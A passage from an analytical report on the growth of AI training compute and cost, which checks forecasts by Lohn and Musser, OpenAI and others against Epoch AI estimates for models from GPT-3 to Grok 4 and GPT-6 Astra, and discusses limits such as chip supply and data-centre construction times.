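The estimate of 35 million is almost certainly too high, as the authors acknowledged, because a data-centre chip costs far more than a gaming graphics card, so the same revenue represents fewer chips. Because the compute trend is exponential, the error again matters less than it seems to. A tenth as many chips would bring the limit forward by about eleven months, and ten times as many would delay it by about a year.

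The third obstacle was engineering, because developers had to split the largest models across many chips. A single copy of Megatron-Turing NLG took up 280 GPUs. Its layers were spread over 35 servers, and each layer was split across the eight GPUs in a server. Each split makes chips wait for one another's results, and Lohn and Musser thought this communication between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

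They gave no date for this limit and did not estimate how much compute it would allow. They reported that some experts doubted developers could split up transformers much further. That worry was reasonable in 2022, but it is a different kind of evidence from the cost projection, which shows that the 3.4-month pace was impossible whatever engineers achieved.

### Whether progress had to turn away from compute

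Because they expected the trend to break, Lohn and Musser concluded that future progress would depend more on better algorithms and specific applications than on more compute, and would require "a partial re-orientation away from the dominant strategy of the past decade". They advised governments to focus on attracting and training researchers instead of outspending rivals on computing power.

They expected compute to keep growing and thought the trend would probably slow gradually. But the end of a 3.4-month doubling is very little evidence of how compute will grow afterward. Compute that doubles every six months still grows a thousandfold in five years.

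Lohn and Musser's own figures left room for growth on that scale. They estimated that a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as GPT-3, would cost about $200 million and use 7,600 GPUs for a year. A model with 100 trillion parameters would cost just over $2 billion and need 83,000 GPUs, or 0.2% of the chips they thought entered data centres each year. That larger run would use about 1,360 times GPT-3's compute (83,000 × 0.163 petaflop/s × 365 days ÷ 3,640). At 5.7 months per doubling, training runs would not reach that size until 2025. Lohn and Musser described $2 billion as within reach of a nation-state, but Carey had found in 2018 that Amazon spent more than ten times as much on research every year.

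The argument about algorithms is also incomplete. Lohn and Musser compared Hernandez and Brown's 25-fold efficiency gain with the 300,000-fold rise in compute. They inferred that compute had contributed more to the performance of leading systems, and that better algorithms could not fully replace it. If they are right, slower growth in compute means slower progress. But that wouldn't mean a laboratory should spend less on compute, because it can combine a better algorithm with a larger cluster.

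Their other evidence was that OpenAI had not yet released a GPT-4. They suggested that OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, which writes computer programs. A 20-month gap between models is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with a laboratory still preparing a larger run. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020.

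Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, revisited the question using Epoch AI's data. Among systems that used at least a tenth of the previous record's compute, he found that a line with a bend fitted far better than a straight one, which contradicts the earlier claim of uninterrupted growth. Lohn now argued mainly from diminishing returns. From OpenAI's published results on a set of programming problems, he calculated that a $10 million model would solve about 64% of them and a $100 million model 74%. He extrapolated that a trillion-dollar model would solve 91%.

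This argument is better than the one from 2022 because it relies on measured performance as well as the cost of an input. It is weaker on how much each improvement is worth. Going from 64% to 74% cuts failures by more than a quarter, and Lohn accepted that small gains might be worth a great deal. He also noted that the best score on the full set of problems at the time, 94.4%, was higher than his forecast for the trillion-dollar model. He took this as a sign that ingenuity could achieve more than spending. Researchers had achieved that score by adapting GPT-4, which he assumed had cost $100 million to train.

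## Growth in training compute and cost from 2023 to 2026

Training compute kept growing quickly after 2022, when Lohn and Musser expected researchers to rely on it less. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 67 times as much as GPT-3. It estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 24 times as much as GPT-4.

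In 2024 Epoch AI measured the trend again with three times as many compute estimates as in 2022. It recommended the figure of 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of recent growth and a baseline for forecasts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

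| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 times | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5 times | 3 to 10 |
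| Google DeepMind's largest | July 2012 to May 2024 | 5 times | 4 to 6 |
| Meta's largest | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7 times | 5 to 10 |
| Frontier language models (dashboard) | since 2020 | 5 times | 4 to 6 |

The rows agree partly because they share data. Most include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023. The second row's sample is too short to rule out growth of 11.5 times a year, the pace of the 3.4-month doubling trend, which falls just inside its interval. The longer samples do rule out that pace.

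As a check, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP by the release of Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Growth of 5 times a year gives 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Both rates give figures close to the estimates for the two models, which are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI had fitted the rates partly to these same models.

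A fairer test uses only data from before GPT-3, when training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 a year for the ten largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, a range that contains the actual figure but spans almost a factor of ten. Doubling every 3.4 months from GPT-3 gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, some 14 times too much.

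### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI also fitted separate trends to the sources of growth among the ten largest models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Length of training | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI found by fitting training compute directly. The estimates differ because developers who publish one of these numbers often leave out another. For 22 models, Epoch AI also knew what share of their advertised speed the chips reached. That share grew by about 1.1 times a year, but the effect and the sample are both too small to change the overall result.

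On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer training for a third and faster chips for the rest. Between AlexNet and Xception, extra chips accounted for half. Nearly three quarters of the growth since 2018 has therefore depended on laboratories paying for more chip time. This matches OpenAI's 2018 explanation that willingness to pay mattered more than better hardware.

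### What the largest runs cost

According to the dashboard, training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, faster than the two earlier estimates of 2.4 and about 3 times. It also shows that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. These figures are consistent with training compute growing 5 times a year, since 5 ÷ 1.49 is 3.4. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

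Estimates for individual models are rough, and their authors did not all count the same things:

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $4.6 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | about $54 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | a few tens of millions |
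| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million |

The GPT-4 cost figure covers amortized hardware and energy. The Llama cost figure is one ninth of Grok 4's cost, the ratio reported in Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*. The Llama compute figure is for the largest version, Llama 3.1 405B.

Epoch AI calculated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways. It first multiplied 246 million hours of use on NVIDIA's H100 chip by a rental price of about $2 an hour. It then estimated how much value the chips lost during the run and added the price of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Both methods gave $490 million. Because both use the same number of hours, their agreement supports the hourly price but not the number of hours. Epoch AI inferred the hours from what it knew about Grok 3, the previous model, and from xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI called "often vague".

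### How the forecasts turned out

Training Grok 4 took about 3,100 times as much compute as training AlphaGo Zero, the record run of October 2017 (1.6 × 10^23 FLOP). That is 11.6 doublings in 93 months, or one every 8 months.

The table compares the earlier forecasts with the outcome. All the compute figures are calculated, and the projections using the two rates from 2022 start at 6 × 10^23 FLOP in February 2022, roughly where the trend line for large-scale systems stood.

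| Forecast | What it implied | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4-month trend from AlphaGo Zero | 2.7 × 10^31 FLOP in July 2025 | 55,000 times too high |
| 3.4-month trend from Lohn and Musser's line | 5.3 × 10^29 FLOP in July 2025 | 1,100 times too high |
| Moore's law (24 months) from AlphaGo Zero | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in July 2025 | about 200 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems (5.7 months) | 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP in July 2025 | 6 times too low |
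| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale systems (10.7 months) | 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in July 2025 | 60 times too low |
| Epoch AI in 2024 (4 to 5 times a year), from Gemini Ultra | 4.5 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 | within 30% |
| Brockman in 2018: five more years of 3.5-month doublings | 2.0 × 10^28 FLOP by June 2023 | about 950 times above GPT-4 |
| Carey in 2018: upper limits on spending | no private run above $20 billion, no government run above $200 billion | held, but never tested |
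| Pesenti in 2019: costs would not reach nine figures | no run costing $100 million | held through 2021, wrong by 2025 |
| Lohn and Musser in 2022: the trend would break within three years | otherwise a $450 billion run by October 2024 | right, but it had already broken |
| Epoch AI in 2023: cost of the most expensive run in 2025 | $380 million (90% interval $55 million to $1.5 billion) | $490 million for Grok 4 |

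How the 3.4-month trend compares with Moore's law depends on the starting point. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, Moore's law came much closer to actual training compute, which weakens the case for remembering the 2018 chart as a successful warning that compute would outpace Moore's law. Starting from the line through the 12 systems in section 2, the 3.4-month trend ends about 4,400 times too high and Moore's law about 2,600 times too low.

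A similar problem affects the rates from 2022. A fitted line runs through the middle of its group of systems, while the record is the largest system. Measuring a forecast that starts from the line against the record therefore exaggerates the error if the forecast growth was too slow and understates it if the growth was too fast. Starting instead from the record in February 2022, Megatron-Turing NLG's 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, reduces the two shortfalls from factors of 60 and 6 to factors of 41 and 4.

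The rate Sevilla and colleagues found for large-scale systems was still much too slow. From Megatron-Turing NLG to Grok 4, the record doubled about every 4.9 months, faster than they had found for large systems over any period that included the stall. The stall had lowered their estimate of growth shortly before it ended. Their all-systems doubling time of 5.7 months, applied to GPT-3 in May 2020, gives 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, which is within 20% of Grok 4. A forecaster using that rate could have been close or several times too low, depending on whether the projection started before or after the stall.

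Spending stayed far below Carey's limits. He had in effect allowed for a private run of 3,900 to 23,000 times AlphaGo Zero's compute at a cost of $20 billion. xAI's Grok 4 reached 3,100 times for about a fortieth of that amount. If AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, as Carey estimated, the price per operation fell about 63-fold in under eight years. However, his estimate included trial runs, and the Grok 4 figure does not. His estimate for the final run alone was $3 million, which implies a 19-fold drop. Both results lie between the slow and fast price declines he had considered.

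Brockman's written testimony was more accurate than his spoken forecast. GPT-4 used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, more than the 32-fold growth that yearly doublings would have produced by mid-2023. But nearly all of that growth came after late 2021, not in the yearly increases he had described as possible.

Pesenti's prediction that training costs would not reach nine figures held for longer than his reasoning justified. GPT-4's final training run cost tens of millions of dollars, and the total exceeds $100 million only with a generous allowance for trial runs. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and would have cost about $450 million at Grok 4's price per operation. Once companies had products to sell, they were able and willing to spend nine figures on training.

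Lohn and Musser's dates for when training runs would become unaffordable depended on a pace of growth in compute that nobody sustained, so they cannot count as failed forecasts. The $2 billion run that they thought a nation-state could afford is a more useful comparison. It would have used about 1,360 times GPT-3's compute, and a company has since paid for Grok 4, which used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute.

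The 2023 cost forecast was the most accurate of those made in advance, although the top of its interval was 27 times the bottom. Its author corrected the trend partly by intuition. He expected costs to grow more slowly after 2025, by 1.6 times a year, and a training run to cost 1% of US GDP ($233 billion) in 2040. If costs grew from Grok 4's level at the dashboard's rate of 3.5 times a year, they would reach that sum in 2030.

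### When the newest model is not the largest

In its 2018 chart, OpenAI assumed that the compute used to train a single model was a good guide to how powerful the best models were. That became less true in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, and very likely took less compute to train.

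Developers first pre-train a language model to predict a very large body of text, then post-train it for use. Post-training increasingly relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more compute in post-training. For models that reason at length before they answer, tripling the small amount of post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling the large amount of pre-training compute.

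In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a laboratory that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same spending on post-training. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold figure is rough and varies by test. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but competitors were gaining on it, and it did not have time to prepare the additional experiments and training problems that would have been needed.

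This saving does not last. By one estimate, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. Once post-training makes up a large part of total training compute, tripling it nearly triples the total. Epoch AI therefore expected growth in the total to resume, perhaps briefly.

The largest training run also no longer reliably produced the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI had pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

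Those improvements use compute that the trend leaves out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final training runs with three companies' total spending on research and development compute. In 2024, final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion. The shares were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to publish their spending because of their stock-market listings. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released.

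Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending rather than of operations. Research probably accounts for a smaller share of operations, because chips often sit idle between experiments. Even so, OpenAI's computing budget for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Its new flagship model in 2025 used less training compute than the previous one, so a forecaster who followed only final training runs would have seen a decline.

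The definition of training compute has become harder to apply. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a small one, the small model's training compute could reasonably include some of the large model's. OpenAI faced an early version of this problem in 2018, when it decided to count the compute used for the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself.

### Estimates that developers do not confirm

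OpenAI published the training compute for GPT-3, but few developers of leading models now do so. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that had probably been trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It graded nine of the estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It could not give a number for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

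When a model's technical details are missing, Epoch AI often estimates its training compute from its performance. Using models with known compute, it fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, then finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score. When Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the compute of known models and estimating it, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

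That accuracy is good enough to place a model on a chart covering many orders of magnitude. But if an analyst infers a model's compute from its test scores, using that model as evidence that more compute produces better scores is circular.

Figures for GPT-4.5's training cost differ by a factor of up to almost eight. The mid-2025 list puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $63 million at Grok 4's price per operation. A few months later, Epoch AI used about $200 million as an illustrative cost, and a footnote in the same article gives a guess of slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million.

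The estimate for Grok 4 may be somewhat high too. An H100 has an advertised speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision, so 246 million H100-hours at full speed would yield 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 57% of that speed, while OpenAI assumed 33% in 2018. Lower-precision arithmetic could explain the difference. At 33%, Grok 4 would have used 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and the doubling time since AlphaGo Zero would be 8.6 months instead of 8.

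### Has any run passed Grok 4?

Epoch AI's research summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the New York Times reported more recently, in October, that training GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September 2026.

The same newspaper series gives 18 quintillion calculations (1.8 × 10^19) for training the first GPT, while OpenAI's own figure of 0.96 petaflop/s-days is equal to 8.3 × 10^19. These figures differ by more than a factor of four even though OpenAI documented the model, so the series' figures for models that OpenAI did not document deserve at least as much doubt.

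OpenAI's statements about the hardware are compatible with 10^27 operations. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Brockman called the training run "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". If each Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many operations a second as an H100 and runs at 33% of its advertised speed, 100,000 of them would need four to five months to reach 10^27. OpenAI did not say how long the run lasted, so this shows only that the number is feasible.

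If the estimate is right, Astra used about twice as much compute as Grok 4, which came 14 months earlier. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, it would have used 6.5 times as much. The estimate would also mean that the record has doubled every 8.5 months since AlphaGo Zero. Two undisclosed runs are not enough evidence of a slowdown, especially since the error in either figure could be as large as the difference between the two.

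### Why construction times could slow growth

In 2025 Epoch AI published an argument that growth in computing would soon slow even if investors had enough money. Nobody knows what a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, so investors are likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, watch how the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next one. Each such step takes longer than the last because it requires bigger things to be built:

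| Spending on compute | What the laboratory has to do | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about half a year |
| $3 billion | build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | build a very large data centre and power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | build new chip factories | 4 to 5 years |

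By this estimate, each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the accumulating delays would postpone it to about 2035.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In discussing possible errors, Epoch AI compares added delays of 4 and 8 months per tenfold increase, although it uses a year elsewhere. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects usually take one to two years. Investors might also learn to predict returns without waiting for a finished product. Because the argument applies to a laboratory's total compute, a laboratory could keep enlarging its biggest run fivefold a year for another year or two by giving that run a larger share.

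Growth in the stock of computing power has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, a 17-fold increase over two years. OpenAI has also committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. This growth is faster than the argument assumed, but it is only a weak test of the argument because companies had planned much of the capacity before the longest delays could affect it.

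The total supply of AI chips gives a clearer sign of a limit. The dashboard shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that the installed total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Training runs that grow 5-fold a year must therefore use an increasing share of the world's chips. That share can still rise. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied laboratories together probably used less than half.

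Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile training run is about 9 months. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a laboratory planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones. Training times for the largest language models have grown 1.4-fold a year and would reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in compute would then fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times (5 ÷ 1.4). Laboratories could make up the difference with more chips, but construction times would then limit them sooner.

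Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, according to the dashboard's projections, more than twice that of the largest known site in late 2026. A nine-month training run using all of it at 33% of its advertised speed would perform 2.9 × 10^28 FLOP by October 2028. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 9.3 × 10^28 FLOP that month, which would require about three such sites. Growth at the same rate from the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra would reach 2.9 × 10^28 FLOP, which Hyperion could supply alone.
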